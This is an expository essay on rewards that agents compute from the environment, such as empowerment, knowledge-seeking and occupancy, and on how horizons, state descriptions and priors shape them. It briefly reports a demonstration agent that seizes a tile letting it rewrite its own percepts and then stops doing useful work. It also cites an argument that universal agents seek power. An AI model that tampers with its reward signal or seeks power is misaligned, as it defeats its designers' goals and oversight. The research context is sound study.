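# Hidden parameters in rewards derived from the environment: states, actions, time and the reference machine

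## What would make a reward non-arbitrary?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns to act in ways that earn as much numerical reward as possible. A person usually decides what earns the reward, such as winning at Go or delivering a parcel to the right address. With an environment-derived reward, nobody supplies a task or goal. The program computes the reward from its own interaction with the world, for instance from how much it has just learned or how much its actions could change the world.

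Such a reward has no value until someone chooses settings that its definition does not fix. These settings, called hidden parameters, determine which situations count as the same, which actions exist, how many steps ahead to look, how much less a late reward weighs than an early one, and what the program believes before it has seen anything. The people who propose these rewards hope to free them from anyone's preferences, and whether they can depends on what the settings do.

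### The basic vocabulary

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis with a software demonstration of theoretical learning agents, describes the usual set-up as a turn-based game between an agent and its environment. On each turn the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation and a reward. The state is the environment's full condition, of which the agent may see only part. In one test world, the agent walks through a maze on a 10 by 10 grid. Its actions are steps to neighbouring tiles, and one tile holds a dispenser that gives a reward with probability 0.75. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of play. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with discounting, which gives later rewards less weight.

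According to Barto, Singh and Lewis in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, a learning algorithm can take its reward from any process that turns states and actions into a number. They trace modern work on intrinsic motivation to the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a program for improvements in its own predictions. They also warn against sorting rewards by where the signal arises, since every reward signal arises inside the agent, including the one for food. To show how a reward for playing with boxes can emerge, they tested 54,000 reward functions on a simulated animal and ranked each by how much the animal ate. The animal would play for the sake of playing, but the experimenters would have picked that reward because it leads to food. A reward counts as environment-derived only if no such outside goal guided its selection.

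Two quantities from information theory recur in the proposals. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For outcomes with probabilities *p*, it equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, a fair draw from four cards has two, and a coin with two heads has zero. Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one variable by observing another. Suppose somebody presses one of four buttons, each equally likely. If each button lights its own lamp, you learn two bits about which button they pressed by looking at the lamps. You learn nothing about which button it was if all four light the same lamp.

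A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any other computer's programs once they are suitably translated. The length of the program needed for a task varies from one such machine to another. For example, a machine with a built-in command for prime numbers can list the first thousand with a shorter program than a machine without that command. Program length matters for an agent with a universal prior, which gives every computable environment some probability and usually gives more to those with shorter programs. Somebody has to choose the machine on which to measure the lengths, called the reference machine.

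### Why want a reward that nobody specifies?

Designing rewards by hand is laborious. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv complained that engineers build most utility functions (scores for how desirable a situation is) for one system and one task, and have to start again for the next. They were also interested in animals, which can try only a tiny fraction of the behaviours open to them and can die from a single wrong action, while evolution corrects the species slowly. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), they suggested that a general score could help wherever no specific drive has evolved yet, and that useful drives might later develop from it.

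Laurent Orseau approached the problem from the theory of general intelligence, starting with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected discounted reward under a universal prior. AIXI makes very few assumptions about its environment, but it depends on a "teacher" who uses rewards to define its tasks. For that reason, Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, denied that it is fully autonomous. In the journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, Orseau (2014) added that one can argue that an agent with this dependence is an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent one.

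An agent can also cheat by altering its own inputs. Ring and Orseau studied such agents, and Aslanides built a small demonstration. His agent searched a maze for the dispenser until a tile that would let it rewrite its own percepts came within its planning range of six steps. It went straight to that tile, and from then on every percept carried the maximum reward and the agent did nothing useful. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau argued that an agent that seeks knowledge has no comparable shortcut, because it would already know the content of any percept it wrote for itself.

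The protection was incomplete. In the same interview, Orseau granted that his 2011 agent works only in deterministic worlds and might stare at a detuned television forever, since it may take noise for information. Orseau et al. fixed this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* by redefining the agent so that noise no longer counts as information. So "reward the agent for what it learns" had at least two readings, which lead to very different behavior when the agent encounters noise.

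### What the proposals claim

A reward that saves labour and protects against cheating would be useful even if it reflected some preference of its designer. Autonomy is a stricter requirement, and the claims of non-arbitrariness relate to it.

Orseau wrote that the goal of his knowledge-seeking agent is "not to maximize arbitrary rewards" but to explore its world completely and optimally. A teacher's rewards are arbitrary because the teacher could have rewarded something else and nothing in the world would have made that a mistake. What there is to learn about a world, however, seems to depend on the world. Orseau's proof that the agent eventually behaves optimally covers "a class of horizon functions", which are rules for how far ahead the agent looks, so at least one setting is already visible in the abstract.

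Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment, the greatest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's next *n* actions can carry to its later sensor readings. An agent has zero empowerment if its hundred possible actions all lead to the same sensor readings, and one bit if it can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable results. They called empowerment a "natural a priori utility function". *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the work that followed, describes the measure as local, universal and task-independent. It is local because an agent can compute it from the dynamics around it, without knowing the whole world. It is universal because the same formula applies to a bacterium in sugar, a chimpanzee in a group and a person with a bank account, or to one robot before and after a change of body. It is task-independent because the calculation uses no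 goal or external reward.

Some of this rests on choices that the same researchers openly describe. Their 2008 article calls the measure local because the agent considers only what lies within a limited time horizon, set by a number *n* that somebody has to choose. *Empowerment*, a second paper from 2005, raises a harder problem. To count an agent's options, one must know when two actions have different results, and Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv admit that information theory leaves open the problem of "defining what to look at". Turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right if only the visible page counts, but a different result if the feeling in each hand counts too. Their solution is to count whatever the agent itself perceives, which depends on the senses an animal has evolved or the sensors an engineer has chosen for a robot.

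Aslanides makes a corresponding concession about knowledge. He writes that knowledge-seeking agents remove the dependence on arbitrary reward signals because knowledge is an objective quantity, "up to a choice of model class and prior". The model class is the set of environments that the agent treats as possible, and the prior is the probability it gives to each of them before seeing any evidence. His maze shows how much the choice of model class can matter. In one class, the possible worlds differ only in the location of the single dispenser, so the agent has nothing left to learn after the first reward. In a second class, the agent treats each tile as a separate unknown. With that class, his knowledge-seeking agent had visited every reachable tile long before step 200 and was still motivated to explore. The maze and the formula for information gain were the same in both cases. The successor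 agent of Orseau and his co-authors works with any countable model class and any prior, which makes it very general but means that someone still has to choose both.

### Two rooms and a locked door

A small example lets us compare the parameters. An agent stands in a corridor with two doors. It must go through one, and the door locks behind it for good.

The ring room has four cells and four buttons. Each button takes the agent to a particular cell from any other, so the agent can always reverse its last move. The branching room starts at one entrance cell with two buttons. Each press takes the agent one level deeper, into one of two new cells, and no button leads back. After four presses the agent reaches one of 16 end cells, where it stays. The room has 31 cells (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16), and the agent will see five of them. In the basic version, the agent knows the layout of both rooms, the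 buttons never fail, and the sensor shows which cell the agent is in.

Four presses in the ring room allow 256 different sequences, but they all end in one of four cells. The branching room allows only 16 sequences of four presses, each ending in a different cell. In a predictable world like this one, an agent that maximises empowerment heads for the state from which it can reach the most future states "within a preset number of actions", as *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* explains. The preset number matters here because the number of reachable cells grows for four steps in the branching room and stays constant in the ring room.

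Neither room contains anything of value, but a person could defend choosing either door. The ring room suits someone who never wants to be stuck, while the branching room suits someone who wants the widest range of outcomes and accepts that the outcome will be final. It would be odd if a formula with no goal in it had to rank one of these attitudes to life above the other.

### Four effects of a parameter

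Changing a hidden parameter can have four kinds of effect, only some of which could conceal a choice of goal.

| Effect of the change | Example in the two rooms | Can it carry a choice of goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Someone renames the cells but keeps them all distinct | No |
| The size of the reward changes | Someone uses natural logarithms instead of base 2, and every value in bits shrinks to about 69% | No |
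| A different state scores highest | A setting lifts the entrance of the branching room above the cells of the ring room | Yes |
| A different policy is best | A setting sends the agent in the corridor through the other door | Yes |

The ranking of states and the best policy usually change together, but either can change without the other. Suppose a setting ranks the branching room highest when the agent is already locked in the ring room. Its best policy stays the same because it cannot get out. The new ranking is still a preference, and it would affect the policy as soon as someone opened the door. The ranking also matters to a biologist who uses empowerment as a fitness score to compare creatures that don't compute it themselves. Discounting can change the best policy without changing the reward of any state. It alters only the weights in the sum, which may be enough to change which door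 the agent should choose, since the branching room offers all its choices early and the ring room offers the same ones forever.

The second row of the table needs some care. Barto and colleagues remark that adding a constant to any reward function leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. This is true of their simulated animal, whose life is not divided into episodes. But in a game that the agent can end, adding a positive constant to the reward at every step would encourage the agent to keep playing. The reward's scale also matters when the agent uses a second quantity alongside it. Aslanides describes an agent, BayesExp, that pursues ordinary reward until the information it expects to gain passes a threshold, and then explores for a while. Switching from bits to natural units without adjusting the threshold would make the agent explore less often. The table therefore applies to an environment-derived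 reward used alone.

### The relocation claim and its rival

According to the relocation claim, hidden parameters move the normative choice (the choice of what is worth pursuing) rather than remove it. Instead of writing "enter the ring room", the designer picks a horizon, or a way of describing states, under which the ring room scores highest, perhaps without noticing that this was a choice between rooms.

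In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues make a similar point about homeostasis, the tendency of living things to hold certain variables steady, such as body temperature or blood sugar. They describe the mechanism as universal and simple, but add that the choice of variables is neither, because evolution selected them and they differ between branches of the animal kingdom. The relocation claim extends this point to their own principle, empowerment, and to knowledge-seeking.

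On the rival view, which is common in the literature, the leftover settings are harmless technical details. Salge and colleagues expect the empowerment formalism to keep the same structure in most situations, "apart from minor niche-dependent parameters". *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, an early paper on AIXI, introduces the agent as a "parameterless model", and Aslanides calls it parameter-free, with the choice of prior in brackets. This view is reasonable, since measuring temperature also requires choosing a scale, and that doesn't make temperature arbitrary. The settings are also few. A hand-written reward could rank any of the 35 cells in the two rooms first, whereas changing a single number for the horizon may produce only two or three different rankings. Even if some choice remains, it could be much smaller than the one the teacher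 used to make. However, Salge and colleagues also report that several choices in applying empowerment "can affect the outcome", so they give the parameters special attention in their survey.

The disagreement is easier to handle one parameter at a time. A parameter's value is canonical if some argument singles it out without appealing to the behaviour someone wants from the agent. The relocation claim is right about a parameter if changing it alters the ranking of states or the best policy, and if it has no canonical value. The rival view is right if changing the parameter affects only the size of the reward, or if a canonical value exists. Choosing a horizon of four because the agent then picks the more interesting room fails the condition, since the argument starts from the desired behaviour. Choosing a time step of one press because nothing in the room can happen faster is an argument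 of the right form, but it still needs a reason why the fastest possible event should set the time step.

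## How are rewards computed from the environment alone?

A hidden parameter's position in the reward formula determines whether it can change the choice of door. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* divides most agents into a learning step that predicts the consequences of actions, a function that scores those consequences, and a rule that picks an action from the scores. A reward derived from the environment supplies the scores, but the designer still has to decide how the agent uses them.

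### Empowerment

Empowerment treats the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a signal by acting and receives one through its sensors, and whatever happens in between may preserve the signal or garble it. The capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry when the sender uses it as well as possible. For a world in state *r*, Salge and colleagues write empowerment as

E(r) = max over p(a) of I(A; S | r)

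Here A is a sequence of *n* actions, S is the sensor reading after the last of them, I is mutual information, and p(a) gives a probability to each sequence. To calculate E(r), a program lists every sequence, works out how likely each final reading is after each one, and searches for the p(a) that maximizes the mutual information.

Empowerment measures only what the agent could do, so the agent never has to act according to this p(a). Most of the calculations in the survey assume that the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance. Salge and colleagues mention an example in which reacting to the sensors during the sequence gave a higher value, so one must also choose whether "a sequence of *n* actions" is fixed in advance or can depend on what the agent senses.

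In a deterministic world the formula reduces to counting. Mutual information equals H(S) − H(S|A), where H(S) is the entropy of the final reading and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the actions. If each sequence has exactly one result, nothing remains uncertain, so H(S|A) is zero and only H(S) is left to maximise. The entropy of a variable with N possible values is highest when all N are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ N. The agent could bring this about by picking one sequence for each reachable reading and giving each a probability of 1/N. Therefore

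E(r) = log₂ N

where N is the number of different sensor readings that the agent can reach with *n* actions.

A robot on an open grid can move in four directions or stay put. It has 3,125 sequences of five actions, but they end on only 61 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, about 5.9 bits. Walls lower its empowerment by putting some squares out of reach. In the two-room example with *n* = 4, the ring room scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits and the entrance of the branching room scores log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The agent in the corridor therefore enters the branching room, although a short enough *n* reverses the ranking.

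Randomness lowers empowerment. If an agent has two buttons, and each lights its own lamp 90% of the time and the other lamp 10% of the time, the capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. If every button in the ring room sent the agent to a random cell, the final reading would still have two bits of entropy, but knowing which button the agent pressed would not reduce it, so empowerment would be zero. Noisy worlds rarely allow a shortcut like the logarithm, so programs usually use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with all action sequences equally likely, repeatedly shifts probability towards those whose results differ most from the average, and stops when the value barely changes.

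An agent's empowerment also depends on how much it knows about its current state. For example, a switch's "up" position might turn a lamp on in half of all rooms and off in the other half. An agent that knows which kind of room it is in can control the lamp, so it has one bit of empowerment. An agent that doesn't know has zero, because "up" and "down" seem equally likely to turn the lamp on. Salge and colleagues show that such extra knowledge never lowers average empowerment.

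Definitions also differ in what they use as the channel's output. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) uses the future state of the environment, while Salge and colleagues use the agent's sensor reading. The two definitions agree when the sensor shows the full state. Otherwise, changing the sensor can change the reward under Salge and colleagues' definition but not under the survey's.

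### Knowledge seeking

Each hypothesis ν in a knowledge-seeking agent's model class has a weight w(ν), which starts at its prior probability, and gives a probability ν(e) to each percept *e* that might come next. The agent's overall forecast averages these probabilities:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e), summed over all hypotheses

After a percept e arrives, Bayes' rule changes each weight from w(ν) to w(ν) ν(e) / ξ(e). A hypothesis ν gains weight if it assigned e a higher probability than ξ did, and its weight drops to zero if it assigned e zero probability.

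Orseau's 2011 agent receives a reward of −log₂ ξ(e), where ξ(e) is the probability it assigned to the percept e, so less likely percepts give larger rewards. The expected reward under ξ is the entropy of ξ, so researchers call the agent entropy-seeking. A variant uses the reward −ξ(e). Aslanides points out that the two rewards differ most for very rare percepts, because −log₂ ξ(e) grows without limit as ξ(e) approaches zero.

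The later information-seeking agent earns the fall in the entropy of its own weights, that is, the reduction in its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Aslanides derives what it expects to earn from its next percept. The derivation begins with the average fall in entropy:

Σ ξ(e) [H(w) − H(w after e)], summed over all percepts

Written out, the entropies contain the logarithms of the old and the new weights. By Bayes' rule, ξ(e) times the new weight of a hypothesis equals w(ν) ν(e). Substituting this and collecting terms gives

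Σ w(ν) Σ ν(e) log₂ [new weight of ν / old weight of ν]

with the outer sum over hypotheses and the inner one over percepts. The ratio of new to old weight is ν(e) / ξ(e), again by Bayes' rule. The inner sum is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(ν‖ξ), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The result is

expected information gain = Σ w(ν) D(ν‖ξ)

The agent expects to learn most from an action when its plausible hypotheses give different predictions about what will follow. If the predictions are all the same, every divergence is zero and the agent has nothing to learn, however unpredictable the outcome is.

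One more line of algebra shows why noise attracts only the entropy seeker. The entropy of the overall forecast splits into two parts:

H(ξ) = Σ w(ν) D(ν‖ξ) + Σ w(ν) H(ν)

An entropy seeker's expected reward has two parts. The first is the expected information gain, which is all that an information seeker earns. The second is the randomness in the world under each hypothesis, which would remain even if the agent knew the truth. Suppose a television shows one of 256 pictures at random, and all the pictures are equally likely under every hypothesis. Each new picture then gives the entropy seeker a reward of eight bits and the information seeker none. In a deterministic world the second part is zero, so the two rewards have the same expected value.

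Aslanides tested this in his maze by adding a source of noise. Both entropy-seeking agents got stuck on the noise and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent explored normally.

In the basic two-room example, the agent already knows everything, so neither room offers any information and a knowledge seeker has no reason to prefer either door. The choice changes if the agent knows the floor plans but not how the buttons are wired. In the ring room, all 24 ways of assigning four buttons to four cells are equally likely. Pressing three different buttons identifies the assignment and yields log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. In the branching room, the two buttons at each of the 15 forks may be either way round. Four presses yield one bit each, four bits in total, and the agent can never go back to test the other 11 forks. Both kinds of knowledge seeker therefore enter the ring room. This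 fits Orseau et al.'s result that the information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

If every end cell of the branching room had one of the random televisions, the information seeker would still enter the ring room. An entropy seeker that looks beyond the fourth press would switch to the branching room, because the television yields eight bits at every step for as long as it runs. The information seeker's choice also depends on assumptions. If it had a manual for only the ring room, that room would be worth zero bits and it would enter the branching room instead.

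Applied to a universal prior, the formula contains two of the hidden parameters explicitly. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, add up entropy or information until a final time step *m*, which they call the agent's lifetime. They set the starting weights to

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for the hypothesis ν on the reference machine U. AIXI uses weights of the same form, so it depends on U as well. No program can compute these lengths in general, but Leike and Hutter prove that a program can approach near-optimal behaviour for both agents by running longer and longer, without ever knowing how close it has come.

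They also show that a technicality can change the best action. Some computable hypotheses allow the world to stop without producing another percept, so the probabilities of the possible percepts add up to less than one. Leike and Hutter describe two such worlds, each with a weight of one half. The first action produces a percept with probability 0.1, and the percept identifies the world. The second produces the same percept with probability 0.5 in both worlds, so the agent learns nothing from it. If the probabilities aren't rescaled to add up to one, an entropy seeker values the first action at about 0.43 bits and the second at 0.5, so it prefers the useless one. With rescaling, the first is worth one bit and the second is worth zero. Rescaling is well justified here because a missing percept isn't knowledge. This justification depends on the meaning of "knowledge", not on the behaviour a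 designer hopes to see.

### Occupying future paths

Empowerment depends on what the agent could do. The maximum occupancy principle rewards variety in what the agent actually does and in what happens as a result. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) introduced it with a reward that is largest when the agent takes an uncommon action and reaches a rare state. Added up over time, the value of a state is

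V(s) = expected sum of γᵗ [α H(A|s) + β H(S′|s, a)]

where *s* and *a* are the state and action at step *t*. H(A|s) is the entropy of the agent's own choice, and H(S′|s, a) is the entropy of the next state given that choice. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, while α and β weight the two entropies. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the principle as an inversion of the usual picture of motivation. Animals would not be curious because curiosity brings rewards; they would seek food and other rewards because these let them go on living and acting.

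The 2022 paper also argues for the formula by proving that weighted path entropy is the only measure of occupancy that is positive, varies smoothly and adds up from one time step to the next. This kind of argument could support a canonical choice, because it starts from conditions on the measure and doesn't mention any desired behaviour. But it settles only the formula's shape, and leaves the weights and the discount factor free.

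In the basic two rooms, each press has only one possible result, so β has no effect. With α = 1, the agent earns two bits per press forever in the ring room and one bit per press for four presses in the branching room. At γ = 0.99, the discounted totals are 200 bits and about 3.9 bits. The agent enters the ring room, as it would at any other value of γ. Empowerment with *n* = 4 chose the branching room because it counts only destinations, and that room has more of them, whereas occupancy also counts routes.

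The weight β can reverse this choice if the random televisions are back in the end cells and the picture on the screen counts as part of the state. Each new picture then earns 8β bits. At γ = 0.99, the branching room overtakes the ring room once β is just over a quarter. The value of β determines whether randomness in the world earns the agent any reward, and the uniqueness proof doesn't establish which value is right.

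Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, extended the principle to worlds that the agent can see only in part. Their agent keeps a belief *b*, which is a probability for each possible hidden state, and updates it by Bayes' rule. The state and the belief together then play the role that the state played before. With β = 0, the best achievable value satisfies

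V(s, b) = ln Σ exp[γ × expected V(s′, b′)], summed over actions

and the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to its term in the sum. It therefore favours actions that lead to valuable situations but never settles on a single one.

One test of this idea was run on a 5 by 5 grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. Every step uses one unit of energy, and a meal restores 15, up to a maximum of 30. Food appears and disappears at random, and the agent can tell whether a source is full only by standing on it. The agent dies at zero energy, and its only available action is then to stay put. The formula contains no preference for life, but death is bad for this agent because having a single available action means zero entropy. The programmer's decision about what a dead agent can do is therefore enough to make the agent look for food.

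Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared the occupancy agent with one based on active inference, a theory in which an agent tries to reach preferred states while reducing its uncertainty. They matched the two for lifespan and for the randomness of their actions as closely as the settings allowed. The occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and spent 26% of its time standing on food, compared with 3.8 times and 41% for the active inference agent. The occupancy agent wandered widely when it had plenty of energy, and headed for food much more directly when its energy was below about half of the maximum.

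The paper states that the occupancy agent has "no parameter to tune", but its simulations use γ = 0.99, which makes the agent look roughly 100 steps ahead, and β = 0, chosen for simplicity. Since the food is random, a positive β would reward the agent for outcomes it can't foresee. The program also rounds beliefs to steps of 0.1. This third setting looks harmless, unlike the other two, because steps of 0.01 gave almost the same values in the three states checked.

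The comparison also depends on settings for the rival agents. Active inference needs a penalty for dying, and the preferences in the experiment imply a penalty of about 1,382. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 100 because the agent then both survives and explores, whereas at 1,382 it lives much longer but hardly roams. Since they chose 100 for the behaviour it produces, it isn't canonical. An empowerment agent in the same world stayed near one food source, but it looked only five steps ahead and the other source was eight steps away. Looking ten steps ahead would have meant checking almost ten million action sequences from every state instead of 3,125. The agent may therefore have stayed there more because of limits on computation than because of the principle of empowerment.

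### Entropic forces, state entropy and curiosity

The idea of scoring routes also has a version in physics. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, looked for a physical link between intelligence and the maximisation of entropy. They proposed a force that pushes a system towards positions from which its possible futures are most varied:

F = T ∇S(x, τ)

S(x, τ) is the entropy of all the paths the system could follow from position *x* over a time τ. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which this entropy rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) describes path entropy as a measure of the arrangements a system could pass through on its way to future states. According to the abstract of *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), the force made tool use and social cooperation emerge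 spontaneously in simple physical systems.

If every sequence of four presses counts as a path, the ring room has eight bits of path entropy and the branching room has four. At the same horizon, the branching room has higher empowerment.

Physics might one day supply a canonical argument for a reward of this kind, one that doesn't depend on a designer's wishes. Salge and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that physical systems tend to produce entropy as fast as possible. They write that if someone derived this hypothesis from basic thermodynamics, the work of Wissner-Gross and Freer would show how a simpler relative of empowerment could arise below the level of biology. When they wrote, however, attempts at the derivation had failed.

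Another proposal scores a policy by how evenly it spreads the agent's visits over the states, regardless of the paths taken. If d(s) is the share of time that a policy spends in state *s*, the policy's score is the entropy −Σ d(s) log₂ d(s). *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) gives a procedure for finding a high-scoring policy. It starts from an arbitrary policy and estimates how often the agent visits each state. It then gives each state a temporary reward equal to the rate at which the score would rise if the agent spent a little more time there. For entropy, this makes rarely visited states the most rewarding. A planner finds a policy that does well on the temporary reward, the procedure adds that policy to a mixture, and the cycle repeats. The procedure also accepts other scores, so the preference for even coverage is an input that someone provides.

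An even spread over the ring room has a state entropy of two bits. In the branching room, a policy that presses buttons at random ends in each of the 16 end cells equally often, which gives about four bits in the long run. But in any single run, the agent spends nearly all its time stuck in just one of those cells. State entropy can rank the branching room first because it measures variety across many runs of the same policy, whereas path entropy and occupancy also count the choices an agent still has later in a run.

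Curiosity rewards are based on the agent's attempts to predict its world. The simplest pays the agent for its prediction error:

reward = difference between the predicted and the actual observation

Like entropy seeking, this reward makes a random television permanently attractive, because nobody can learn to predict it. Rewarding learning progress avoids the problem:

reward = error before learning − error after learning

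Salge and colleagues describe several relatives of this idea. Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity keeps an agent away from situations that are either fully predictable or completely random, and a method by Kaplan and Oudeyer rewards an agent for getting better at predicting future states. Other rewards favour predictability itself. They tend to settle an agent in a stable environment where little happens, unless the designer adds something to keep its behaviour varied. One remedy is to reward predictive information, the mutual information between the past and the future, which is high only when the future is predictable and the past was eventful enough to help predict it.

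All these rewards depend on the predictor. If a television repeats a long coded sequence, a simple predictor treats it as noise, but a better one steadily improves at predicting it. The predictor's starting assumptions therefore affect the reward much as a prior does in knowledge seeking.

### Does a universal agent maximise empowerment?

If the best possible learning agent maximised empowerment anyway, that would be a strong reason to think that empowerment isn't arbitrary. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue for a connection of this kind. They start from Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own future actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Self-AIXI keeps a weighted mixture ζ of candidate policies and gradually improves it. They add a penalty term to Self-AIXI's objective, which is a constant λ times a measure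 of how far ζ is from the optimal policy.

Variational empowerment is an approximation to the exact quantity. To compute mutual information between actions and outcomes, you need to know how likely each action sequence is given the outcome, which is often too hard to work out. The approximation uses a guess and pays for its errors:

variational empowerment = empowerment − divergence between the true distribution and the guess

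Hayashi and Takahashi take the optimal policy as the true distribution and ζ as the guess. The divergence is then the same as the one in Self-AIXI's penalty. As the agent learns, ζ approaches the optimal policy, the divergence shrinks to zero, and variational empowerment rises to its upper limit. They conclude that universal agents maximise empowerment and seek power partly for its own sake.

The argument assumes that agents choose actions with probabilities that rise with the actions' value, whereas AIXI itself always takes the best action. It also requires the penalty constant λ to be greater than zero, although the original Self-AIXI has no such penalty. The true environment must have a positive weight in the agent's prior, and the set of candidate policies must be rich enough. The paper reports no experiments.

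Even granting all this, the conclusion is weaker than the title suggests. The upper limit is the empowerment available in the agent's current situation, and closing the gap to it doesn't move the agent to a situation with a higher limit. Suppose a teacher gives AIXI one point of reward for every press in the ring room and none in the branching room. Once AIXI has learned this, it enters the ring room, where its four-step empowerment is two bits, and gives up the four bits available in the branching room. Hayashi and Takahashi also argue that high rewards often require an agent to keep control over its surroundings. That is plausible as a tendency, but it concerns environments where reward and control go together, and the equations don't establish that they always do. The result also doesn't remove the teacher, because AIXI still receives its rewards from outside.

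### Where each parameter enters

The table uses the symbols from the formulas. "Absent" means that the parameter doesn't appear in the reward itself, although it may still matter when an agent has to learn how the world works or add up its rewards over time. This distinction matters most for the reference machine. Empowerment, occupancy and state entropy assume known dynamics (the probabilities of each action's results), but if an agent estimated these probabilities with a universal prior, its estimates would depend on the reference machine. Someone also has to choose the weights α and β, the strength T and the constant λ, which don't belong to any of the five columns.

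| Reward | State description | Actions and time step | Horizon | Discounting | Reference machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | S: which final readings count as different | A: the sequences over which p(a) ranges | *n* | Absent | Absent if the dynamics are known |
| Entropy seeking | *e*: which percepts count as different | The forecast ξ(e) depends on the chosen action | Lifetime *m* | Absent with a fixed lifetime; otherwise γ | U, through w(ν) and ξ(e) |
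| Information seeking | *e*, and the differences between the hypotheses ν | The forecasts ν(e) depend on the chosen action | Lifetime *m* | Absent with a fixed lifetime; otherwise γ | U, through w(ν) and ξ(e) |
| Maximum occupancy | *s* throughout, and S′ in the β term | A in the α term | No cut-off; γ sets the effective length | γ | Absent if the dynamics are known |
| Causal entropic force | *x*: the variables that make up a path | No set of actions; the physics determines the paths | τ | Absent | Absent |
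| State entropy | *s* in d(s) | Only through the policies available | The period over which visits count | Absent unless early visits count for more in d(s) | Absent if the dynamics are known |
| Prediction error and learning progress | What the agent has to predict | The time between a prediction and its check | How far ahead the agent predicts | Absent from each reward; γ may enter the sum | Absent unless the predictor uses a universal prior |

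## How does the description of states change the reward?

One way to change a description of states is to rename them, which gives each state a new label but keeps them all distinct, as when someone numbers the cells of the ring room instead of lettering them. The other is to merge several states under one label or, in reverse, split one state into several. If renaming the states changes a reward, the reward depends on notation, which looks like a defect in the formula. A reward that changes when someone merges states depends on which differences in the world count, and that is much closer to a choice of goal.

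### Renaming

When there are finitely many states, the mutual information between actions A and sensor readings S is

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)], summed over all actions and readings

The labels *a* and *s* only identify the probabilities. Changing the labels puts the same terms in a different order, so the sum stays the same. Renaming does not change ordinary entropy for the same reason.

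Continuous states are more troublesome. A position on a line can take infinitely many values, each with probability zero, so the formula for entropy has to use the density p(x), the probability per unit of length:

h(X) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx

This quantity is the differential entropy, which Salge and colleagues warn can be infinite or negative. If a position is spread evenly over a stretch of length L, its density there is 1/L and h(X) = log₂ L. A position spread evenly over 0 to 1 has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over 1 to 1.5 has −1 bit. An agent rewarded for entropy would prefer to wander over the first stretch.

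Now suppose the programmer records the cube of the position. This is only a renaming, because every position has one cube and no two positions share it. An engineer does the same by recording the volume of a cube-shaped tank instead of the length of its side. Near position *x*, cubing stretches lengths by a factor of 3x², which divides the density by 3x². The entropy becomes

h(X³) = h(X) + average of log₂(3x²)

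The average of log₂ x is about −1.443 over 0 to 1 and 0.312 over 1 to 1.5, and log₂ 3 is about 1.585. The correction is therefore 1.585 − 2.885 = −1.30 bits for the first stretch and 1.585 + 0.624 = 2.21 bits for the second.

| Where the agent wanders | Entropy of the position | Entropy of its cube |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 0 to 1 | 0 bits | −1.30 bits |
| Evenly over 1 to 1.5 | −1 bit | 1.21 bits |

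The agent now prefers the second stretch, although nothing in the world has changed. The minus signs don't cause this switch, which also happens if we cut the scale into bins 0.01 wide. The positions then fill 100 bins in the first stretch and 50 in the second. Their cubes fill 100 bins in the first stretch, where many of the values crowd together at the bottom of the scale, and about 238 in the second.

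A change of units cannot reverse the ranking, because it adds the same amount to both entropies. Switching from metres to centimetres, for example, adds log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, to each. Only a description that stretches some regions more than others can reverse the ranking. The rewards this can affect are those that use the entropy of a continuous quantity directly, such as state entropy, entropy seeking and the β term of the maximum occupancy principle.

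Mutual information doesn't change under cubing because it is a difference of two entropies, h(X) − h(X|A). Cubing adds the average of log₂(3x²) to each of them, and the two additions cancel. The Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't change either, since it depends on the ratio of two densities and cubing divides both by the same factor. Empowerment and expected information gain therefore don't depend on the choice of coordinates. This counts in favour of the rival view, as these two rewards lack a hidden parameter that state entropy has.

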